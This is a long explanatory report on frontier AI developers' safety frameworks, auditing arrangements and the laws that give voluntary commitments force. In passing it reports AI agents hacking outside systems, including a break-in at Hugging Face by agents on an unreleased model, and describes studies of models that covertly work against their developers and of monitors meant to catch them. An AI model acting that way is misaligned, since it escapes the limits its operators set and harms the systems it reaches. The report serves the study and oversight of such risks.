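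OpenAI described the revision as a tightening. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) argued that safety would increasingly depend on real-world safeguards, and promised a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for reducing them. An outside blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised the clearer link between tests and safeguards and the new attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it said the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because it left open how sure OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked.

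An internal safety group at OpenAI reviews the tests and recommends what to do. The company's leadership can overrule the group, and a board committee oversees the decision. In May 2026 OpenAI added a separate document for Californian and European law (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for the company's most serious decisions and includes practices that the law does not require.

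**Google DeepMind** has widened its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework now covers models that manipulate people, an area OpenAI stopped testing, and applies some safeguards to high-risk uses inside the company. It also has new, lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute credited the company with sound security levels for model weights.

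They also found that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its safety framework. The newer version leaves the decision about whether a model is safe enough to release to "the appropriate governance function" and names no single person responsible, so an outsider who suspected a breach would not know whom to ask. It also describes no internal or external audit.

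### When a rival lowers its guard

The clauses about competitors rest on an argument about marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds when other companies' models are already available. If a rival has already released a model that helps people build weapons, withholding a similar one protects few people, while the careful company loses customers and influence. A commitment to pause is instead based on absolute risk, meaning how dangerous the model is in itself.

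Small increases in risk can add up. Suppose the first dangerous model on the market creates a 2% chance of a catastrophe, and each similar model adds half a percentage point because it gives attackers another set of safeguards to try. If five more companies each released such a model, each could fairly call its own contribution small, but together they would raise the chance to 4.5%.

According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI has attached three conditions to its clause: the overall risk of severe harm must not increase, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's. If two developers both followed the third condition, the less careful one could never cite the other as a reason to lower its safeguards, so the decline between them would stop after one step. How far standards could fall would then depend on the least careful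 developer with a comparable model and no such rule.

Anthropic's check is internal. When a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must both explicitly approve the decision. In other cases, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can decide.

The Institute's reviewers thought such clauses encourage a race to the bottom. The clauses are also hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, which makes no exception for a rival's behaviour. The companies might answer that, because they set their own thresholds, they can define them relative to the rest of the industry. But a threshold that moves whenever a competitor releases something dangerous no longer marks a level of risk that anyone considers intolerable.

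In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive expressed support for a pause, but the same condition applied. Each wanted several well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify, and none promised to stop first.

### Reports that came late or not at all

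Some disputes concern missing or late safety documentation. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, then published a short one about three weeks later. Google explained that the first release had been experimental. That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

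xAI's case is clearer, because it set the date itself. It published a draft framework in February 2025 and undertook to replace it within three months, then missed the deadline and finished the document on August 20. In July it had released Grok 4, its most capable model, without a safety report, and it published one only in August.

The pledges defined "release" and "frontier model" loosely, so Google and OpenAI could each defend themselves by deciding what the terms covered. Google's defence is weaker, because people can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one. The public also used Gemini 2.5 Pro for three weeks while only Google knew how it had performed in safety tests. California's law has since narrowed this gap by requiring developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model.

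The 2023 pledge also did little about companies' internal use of models before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing of a model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". This did not break the pledge, which was about making products safe before the public gets them. Yet the Hugging Face break-in of 2026 began with an unreleased model inside OpenAI.

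### The 2026 scorecard

The *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, is the broadest recent assessment of the companies. Seven experts graded nine of them on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey that five companies answered. The table shows the companies' grades beside their records on the Seoul promise.

| | Overall grade and score | Grade for safety framework | Seoul promise to publish a framework |
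|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | Kept |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Kept |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Kept |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | Kept |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | Not kept |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | Never signed |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | Kept |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | Never signed |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | Not kept |

OpenAI's grade in the index is a C, as its tables show. One sentence gives the company a C+, but that grade starts at 2.3 on the index's scale, above OpenAI's score. xAI kept the Seoul promise to publish a framework but still received a failing grade overall, two places below Z.ai, which broke the promise. Whether a company has published a framework is evidently a poor guide to how reviewers judge the rest of its conduct.

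OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek all received lower grades than in the previous edition, and only Meta's grade rose. The lower grades may not all reflect worse behaviour. The Institute kept 35 indicators from that edition and added two, on safety incidents and military use, either of which could lower a grade. The reviewers also chose their own weights for the indicators.

The index also gives companies credit for things most of them never promised to do, such as answering the Institute's own survey or having leaders who endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports Mistral's objection that the index's framework does not suit how the company develops models. That is a reasonable complaint about some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the safety framework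 it promised in Seoul.

The survey gave the reviewers some information that Wang and colleagues, who used only published material, did not have. But the answers came from the companies themselves. The Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. For example, its finding that Anthropic has carried out most of its framework is based on Anthropic's answer to the survey.

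## Outside auditors and promises that can be checked

Outside auditors with enough access could check what AI companies say about their own conduct. More precise promises would also help, because many that the companies have made are too vague for even a diligent auditor to test.

### Five parts of a checkable promise

A promise is fully checkable if it has these five parts:

- a specific act, described closely enough that two strangers would agree on whether it had happened
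- a date by which the company will do it
- evidence that would show whether the company did it
- somebody independent of the company to examine that evidence
- a consequence if the company did not do it

A bare promise to keep a model's weights secure has no deadline, measurable limit, specified evidence, outside checker or consequence for failure. A developer could instead promise that by March 31 no more than 20 employees will be able to copy the weights. The evidence would be the list of people with access and the system's logs. An outside security firm would compare the two and publish the number of employees who could copy the weights. If it was above 20, the company would stop training its next model until it had fixed the problem.

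The first four parts let outsiders find out whether a company kept its word, and the fifth gives the company a reason to keep it. xAI had set a deadline for its safety framework, so anyone could see that the company missed it, but xAI had set no penalty for missing it. A promise can have all five parts and still be about the wrong thing. The chemical industry's auditors could confirm that a company had a management system, but emissions did not change.

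### What the six companies signed

The White House accord runs to one page of text and a page of signatures. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main clauses, which commit companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its makers intend, both in training and after release. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
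2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the line about hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each disclosed tests in which their models reached outside systems.

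Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. The December statement on deadlines lists SpaceX, xAI's parent company, instead of xAI. Hindustan Times reports that Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir came to the meeting but did not sign. The missing signatures from Amazon and Microsoft matter most, since both companies had published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit.

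The signatories disagreed about how much they had done. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as if it had finished the job.

Basu mentions a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI already had people who noticed the danger but nobody who could make executives act. The second and fourth layers are meant to prevent this kind of failure, but whether they would depends on how much power the team and the committee have, which the accord leaves to each company.

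### What the deadlines leave open

The September text contained no dates. The companies agreed on dates at a December 3 meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The commitments and dates below come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Promise | Date | What would show it | What it leaves open |
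|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 | An announcement, or staff whom the auditor can meet | The team's size and powers |
| Hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026 | The auditor's name and terms | What the auditor examines, when it finishes and who reads the report |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | December 31, 2026 | The roadmap | The dates in the roadmap, which each company sets |
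| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | January 31, 2027 | The standards, if the company publishes them | How strict a minimum has to be |
| Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | January 31, 2027 | Minutes, if the company releases them | What follows from a bad review |

Each row now has an act and a date, a real improvement on September, but none has a consequence. The accord also doesn't appoint anyone to confirm that a company met its deadlines, and Business Standard points out that it sets up no common auditor or single testing method. Trump said in September that he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, which might have filled the gap, but he named no members and did not explain how it would work.

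The order of the deadlines is also a problem. Under the third layer, the auditor assesses whether controls operate "as intended", and the company's own standards define what it intended. Those standards are due a month after the company must have an auditor. A company could therefore hire an auditor before either of them knows the standard for the audit, then write one that its existing controls already meet. Bear Stearns met its capital requirements until it collapsed, so meeting a standard doesn't guarantee that a company is safe.

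The board committees will have little audit material to review when they meet in January. An auditor who starts on December 31 has one month before the committee is supposed to meet, and no deadline for finishing. For comparison, the evaluator Transluce will spend six weeks inside OpenAI on a pilot study of a single set of tests. The committees will probably be able to confirm that a team exists and that the company has signed a contract, but not that the controls work.

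The auditor's job also changed between the two documents. In September it was to assess a company's controls. In the White House statement quoted by CNA, it is to "monitor model safety", which could mean watching models continuously or reading a quarterly report. OpenAI and Anthropic already have outside evaluators on their premises, so they can expect to meet this deadline under either reading. The other four could meet it by hiring a firm to do a much smaller job.

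### What an auditor needs to see

Suppose an auditor has to check the accord's clause about models entering technical systems in unintended ways. With only the released product, she can set up a practice network and see whether the model breaks out of it. That tests the model but not the company's controls. To check the controls, she needs records of what the company's own AI agents did, the alerts its monitoring software raised, and permission to plant misbehaviour and see whether the software catches it. She also needs to ask engineers which alerts they ignored.

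METR, the nonprofit evaluator, has worked with most of these kinds of evidence. When it reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to the raw chains of thought, which are the working notes a model writes before it answers. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR designed that exercise to assess a company at regular intervals instead of one model at each release, so it can cover models that the public never sees.

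Auditors also need the right version of a model. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside tests on early checkpoints, which are copies saved before a model's release. But the team that tested GPT-4 and later became METR warned at the time that a reliable judgment would require the final version and the ability to train it further themselves, according to a passage quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*.

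Access is of little use to outside auditors without enough time. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI. They had two days on site at first and six in the end. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the volume of material forced them to hand much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Human auditors will not keep up by reading everything themselves, and short visits will miss things until their AI tools improve.

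Two research proposals describe fuller audits. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Homewood and colleagues describe reviews in which an outsider checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. They concede that such reviews cost money and can embarrass the company or leak secrets, but argue that practices from other industries can reduce these problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes broader audits, in which auditors with secure access to confidential information would verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against outside standards. It sorts audits into four levels of assurance, from a time-limited look at particular systems to continuous checking that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

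By that measure, the accord sets a modest standard, because an auditor can confirm that controls operate as intended without judging whether they are adequate.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic gave its reasons in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the evidence for its safety decisions would help attackers or competitors if made public, so it shows that evidence to evaluators who can publish their conclusions. A Reuters story carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as negotiations over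 the terms went on.

| | What they examine | Access | Publication and redaction | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | Six staff, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto, narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | No end date reported |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Under OpenAI's general rules for assessors | One phase, with a second study still to agree |
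| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six staff, for agreed claims, models and periods | Two reports, with redaction of confidential material | Four months |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts | Editorial control, but nothing on models used only internally | Six weeks, with a follow-up planned for early 2027 |
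| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Researchers working at OpenAI | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published | Not reported |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic is the broadest. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models stay off limits, but Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic's other evaluators get less. It is building three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need its permission to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, two of the dangers that the accord names.

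OpenAI announced its four assessors on November 16. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common rules for them, including a disclosure period before publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the company had asked in September for time to fix findings before anyone published them. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but less sense for a finding that the company ignored a warning.

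OpenAI chooses which of its employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can propose others. If somebody OpenAI has not approved approaches the assessors, they have to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an approved engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it some other way, for example from logs. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits the conclusions.

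Employees also have reason to be cautious because OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved with the METR report on Hugging Face, ostensibly over how they shared information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, employees who remember them will think before raising a concern with an assessor. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that all three regard the new terms as a retreat from what Sam Altman promised. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues why they were haggling with auditors over small improvements in access when Altman had already committed to all of it.

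The critics have a good case on the wording. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. This carries more weight than outside critics' complaints because Transluce negotiated the terms and has good reason to preserve its relationship with OpenAI. Mother Jones is harsher, though its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. OpenAI answers that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Altman has not yet kept his pledge, and the 2027 follow-up with Transluce will be the first good test of whether OpenAI means to keep it.

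The rule against publishing anything about internal models is probably the most important limit on Transluce. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, and Transluce could not tell the public anything about a model like that. OpenAI's board committee on safety and security would still receive the unredacted findings. That is roughly how the accord's fourth layer should work, but it relies on the committee to act on a report that nobody outside can read.

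None of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, as thezvi points out. OpenAI presents the program as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but the program only partly matches those commitments. Apollo will study whether safeguards would detect a model that works against its developers, which directly concerns controls. METR's broader study of OpenAI's monitoring would match the commitments even better, but METR and OpenAI have agreed on it only in principle. None of the four assessments covers biological or chemical threats.

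### Who lets the auditor in

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison holds for access but fails on the more important matter of who chooses the examiner. A bank examiner works for the regulator, and the bank cannot pick a different one, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators. OpenAI also approves the individual staff members Transluce sends.

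Letting a company choose its own auditor can skew results even if everybody is honest. Suppose ten competent auditors would each judge the same set of controls, and seven would find them inadequate. A company that talks to all ten before hiring can choose one of the other three, and the public sees only a favourable report.

Auditors' financial ties to the companies they assess are the more familiar worry. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and office space. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it can afford to lose a client. Goodfire is the hardest case. By one report, OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire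 turned the idea down. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it is not an audit. It is mainly meant for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

Operational dependence is harder to remove, because nobody can assess a company's internal systems unless the company grants access. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce's published terms do not cover who may end the pilot early. The details of the longer study in 2027 are not final, so OpenAI could offer less access for it if it disliked the first report. The accord would not stop a signatory from replacing its auditor after a critical report.

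Companies have security reasons to keep control over outside audits. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with employee-like access at several developers would be an attractive target for anyone who wanted their secrets. That risk justifies checks on people and devices and some redactions, but it does little to justify letting a company decide which of its employees an auditor may interview.

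The evaluators' main protection is the right to describe the limits on their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats OpenAI's agreement to it as essential. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Readers can then treat a refusal as evidence, though they still won't see what the company withheld. The right works best when refusals are rare enough to attract attention, because people will stop reading the lists of refusals if every report has a long one.

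The six signatories could use the same device to make their auditor promise checkable without waiting for a law. Each could publish its auditor's name and terms by December 31 and set a date for the first report. The auditor would be free to list anything it asked to see but did not. If either side ended the arrangement early, both would publish their reasons. A consequence for failing the audit is harder to get, because a company would have to agree in advance to something it would dislike, such as keeping a model out of internal use until the auditor confirmed that its controls worked.

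## Guidance, and how voluntary standards gain legal force

Companies rarely include penalties in their own promises, but the law can penalize them for breaking those promises. Consumer protection law already applies to some public promises, and several newer statutes either reward companies for following a voluntary framework or require them to publish their own. How much legal force a promise gains depends on the wording of each rule.

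### What guidance does by itself

Guidance is published government advice that nobody has to follow. The best-known example for AI is the Risk Management Framework that NIST, the US standards agency, released in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and describes the outcomes a company should reach without prescribing how to reach them. A 2024 companion for generative AI covers twelve kinds of risk and suggests more than 200 actions, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). A company with no risk specialists can start from that list, which takes less work than writing its own.

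CAISI, NIST's testing center, has begun to write guidance specifically for frontier developers. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, October 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that compromise its operator's limits, although neither the operator nor an attacker told it to. Without a shared definition, a developer that counts only serious break-ins will look safer than one that counts every escape from a test environment.

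The incident response practices run from preparation to reporting, and the last three cover telling affected parties, the government and the public. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a working group of a NIST consortium commented on the text. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists plans to update the agency's general guide to cybersecurity incidents and to work on how developers share information about them. The draft on measuring uplift, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), could eventually let outsiders compare two companies' claims that their models add little danger.

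Guidance can also affect a lawsuit. If a model harms somebody who then sues for negligence, the court has to decide whether the developer took reasonable care, and it may consider what recognized guidance recommended. The court doesn't have to treat the guidance as decisive, but a developer that ignored it will have to explain why.

There is little evidence on whether guidance changes what companies do. In a survey in Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of an annual report on AI, 33% of organizations named the NIST framework as an influence on their practices in 2025, and 60% named the EU's data protection law, which carries large fines. That law is also older and covers much more of what companies do, so fines may explain only part of the gap. Organizations that named the NIST framework have not necessarily followed it.

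*Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026) examines where the NIST framework stops working inside an organization. The researchers had a language model play four roles at a lender, from the owner of an AI system up to a senior executive. In each run, the simulated employee applied the framework to one of two AI systems and one of three hard cases, such as an unexplained gap in lending to a protected group. Another run of an AI model then scored the 120 answers. The simulated employees easily turned the framework into tasks for their own jobs, but had more trouble getting a warning to somebody with the authority to act on it and getting a decision back. Risk plausibly fell only where they did both and the framework fully suited the AI system. The framework suited a simple credit-scoring model better than a chatbot-style assistant that underwriters used.

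The two researchers say their test does not predict how real staff would behave, and a lender is very different from a frontier developer. Still, their result resembles what happened with Responsible Care, where chemical companies completed the listed activities but their emissions did not fall any faster.

### A broken promise as deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company intended to deceive. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, the law firm Kelley Drye's response to the July 2023 White House pledges, argued that the FTC could enforce them on this basis.

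One of those pledges was to have outsiders as well as staff test AI systems before release. Suppose a company that signed it repeats the promise on its website, then skips the outside tests for a new model because a rival is about to launch. The FTC would have to prove four things:

1. The company made the claim to consumers. Its own website is good evidence of this, and a document it gave to the White House is weaker evidence.
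2. The claim was false or misleading. An intention that changes later is not automatically a deception, so the case is much stronger if the company left the promise online after it had stopped keeping it. The company might also argue that the pledge did not cover this model, since the July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market.
3. Reasonable consumers would have understood the claim as the FTC does. The company could say that a contractor's two-day check counts as outside testing.
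4. The claim was material. The FTC presumes that express claims are. The company could reply that hardly anyone chooses a chatbot by its safety tests, though a hospital or a bank might.

Sayyed (2026), in comments to the FTC for the think tank TechFreedom, stresses that AI products are not exempt from Section 5 and refers to claims that are "express" and "falsifiable". The agency's recent AI cases have involved claims of this kind. Workado, for example, advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate, and the FTC alleged that the true figure was 53%. Most safety promises are much harder to disprove than an accuracy figure.

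Winning such a case would normally produce an order to stop the deception, but no fine. Civil penalties, of more than $50,000 per violation, generally come when a company breaks an existing order. In 2011, Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises to users. It agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order eight years later, in 2019, and a frontier model would be long out of use after that much time.

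Furchtgott-Roth and Arner object that the FTC was not a party to the pledges and has no authority over their subject matter. That objection would be strong if the FTC tried to make a company carry out the tests, but it is weaker if the FTC charges a company with telling customers about tests it had not run. The FTC also had no special authority over Facebook's privacy settings when it charged the company with deceiving users about them.

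The more serious weakness is that a company can avoid the charge by openly dropping the promise or by making it vague from the start. Precise promises create a legal risk that vague ones do not, so stricter enforcement could make promises less informative. A company can also qualify what it says. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* reports that under a policy the agency proposed in July 2026, companies can shape what consumers expect by disclosing their practices clearly and repeatedly.

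Enforcement also depends on who runs the FTC. In 2024 the agency imposed an order on Rytr, an AI writing service, over a tool that could produce fake customer reviews. It later canceled the order, having decided that the order burdened innovation and conflicted with the Trump administration's AI policy, according to JD Supra's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards*. The reversal shows that a later commission can cancel an order against an AI company, but it is weak evidence of how the agency would treat a broken promise, because Rytr's case concerned possible misuse by customers.

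### Texas and the safe harbor

A safe harbor is legal protection for a company that follows a stated standard. Texas included one in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The act bans building or deploying AI with intent to, for example, encourage suicide or crime, or unlawfully discriminate against a protected group. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and a company gets 60 days to fix a violation before facing a penalty. A violation that cannot be fixed carries the maximum penalty, $200,000.

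Under the act, a company is not liable if it both discovers its own violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with NIST's generative AI guidance or another recognized risk framework. The act also protects companies that find violations through adversarial testing or user feedback, whether or not they follow a framework.

This usefully gives companies a reason to look for their own faults. But the safe harbor removes only a narrow liability, because the attorney general has to show intent. A frontier developer that was merely careless about biological weapons would probably not need it. It is also unclear what substantial compliance means for guidance that has more than 200 suggested actions and no pass mark.

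Legislatures can withdraw such rewards quickly. Colorado's 2024 AI law would have let companies use the NIST framework or the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 as the basis for a defense. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* reports that Colorado repealed and replaced the law in 2026. NIST's framework did not change, but a company that had adopted it for that defense lost its main reason for using it.

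### Publish a framework, then follow it

California's SB 53, also in force since January 1, 2026, removes most of the obstacles that the FTC would face. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earns over $500 million a year must publish and follow a safety framework. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that includes how far outsiders took part in assessing the risks. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

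Suppose the company in the FTC example writes outside testing into its SB 53 framework and then skips it. California's attorney general has to prove that the company is large enough to be covered, that the promise was in the framework when the model came out, and that the company did not keep it. The state does not have to show that a customer read the promise or cared about it. If the company also announces that it followed the framework, that is a separate violation. The release report would help prove both violations, because an accurate report would show that no outsider had tested the model.

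Under SB 53, the company can still drop a commitment by changing its framework first, provided that it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore lets a developer abandon a promise if it does so openly, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it removed the commitment to pause from its own policy.

A company can also keep its legal promises separate from its public ones. OpenAI has a document for Californian and European law that is separate from its Preparedness Framework. California probably cannot force OpenAI to follow a practice that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, although lying about that practice could still break the ban on misleading statements.

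New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, follows a similar plan and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The FRONTIER Act would bring the same approach into federal law.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status on December 5, 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | In committee |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
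| False statements | Bans misleading the public about catastrophic risk or, for large developers, about following the framework | Penalizes false statements | Bans knowing falsehoods in the report published with each model |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million per violation per day |

In June, Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compared the first federal draft with the state laws. Illinois lawmakers had passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before. OpenAI treats the three states' laws as a consensus that Congress should adopt. The laws share a common core, but the Institute for Security and Technology warns that the existing state laws, voluntary commitments and European code differ in their definitions, thresholds and reporting formats. Combining them would take substantial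 drafting work.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of a developer that SB 53 covers in full. The federal bill's penalty could be much larger because it accrues daily. A company that published its framework 30 days late would owe up to $1 million in a state that counted the delay as one violation, but up to $30 million under the bill.

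### Europe's code and Japan's duty to cooperate

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models but leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. A developer that doesn't sign the code still has these duties and must show the European Commission that it has another adequate way of complying, so it mainly loses a convenient form of proof.

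In the summer of 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. In the United States a company that declines a voluntary arrangement usually has no further obligations, but in Europe Meta still has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

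Signing the code gives a company only partial protection. The act gives a formal presumption of compliance only to companies that follow official European standards, which are more formal than the code and come later. But the Commission has to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Officials can also revise the code without amending the act, so the detailed methods for meeting the act's duties can change faster than the duties themselves. This is probably the most useful feature for other governments to copy, but it depends on having a statute with real penalties, because developers would otherwise have little reason to prove they comply.

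Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, directs companies that develop or use AI to make efforts of their own and to cooperate with government measures. The government must study cases in which improper use of AI has harmed people's rights or interests, and can then give companies guidance and advice. The act contains no penalties, even for companies that ignore the advice.

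Unlike ordinary guidance, this gives officials a legal basis for asking questions, and a company that refuses to answer goes against a stated duty. It may work well on firms that care about their standing with the Japanese government, but a foreign developer with few staff or customers in Japan has much less to lose by refusing.

### The Frontier Act and money for CAISI

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, would turn several of the industry's voluntary practices into duties. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that Obernolte introduced it on July 23, 2026, and that the House referred it to committee. It sets three levels of obligation:

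- Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents.
- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months, would also have to publish and follow a safety framework. An outside auditor would check each year whether it had done so.
- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department.

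The licensed verifiers would do more than the auditors in the White House accord, who only assess whether a company's controls operate as intended. They would judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate, report at least every six months, and send each report to the government and the company at the same time. They would also list any limits on their access. The bill counts safeguards as adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This principle is sensible, but there is no agreed method for applying it, which would require weighing, for example, faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic.

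A verifier who found a weakness would recommend corrections, and the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do. The bill sets no penalty for not making a recommended correction, although later regulations might. The Commerce secretary could suspend a model only after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe, which the bill defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violations could bring up to ten years in prison. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the licensed-verifier model and supports the bill, wants the government to have milder tools it could use earlier.

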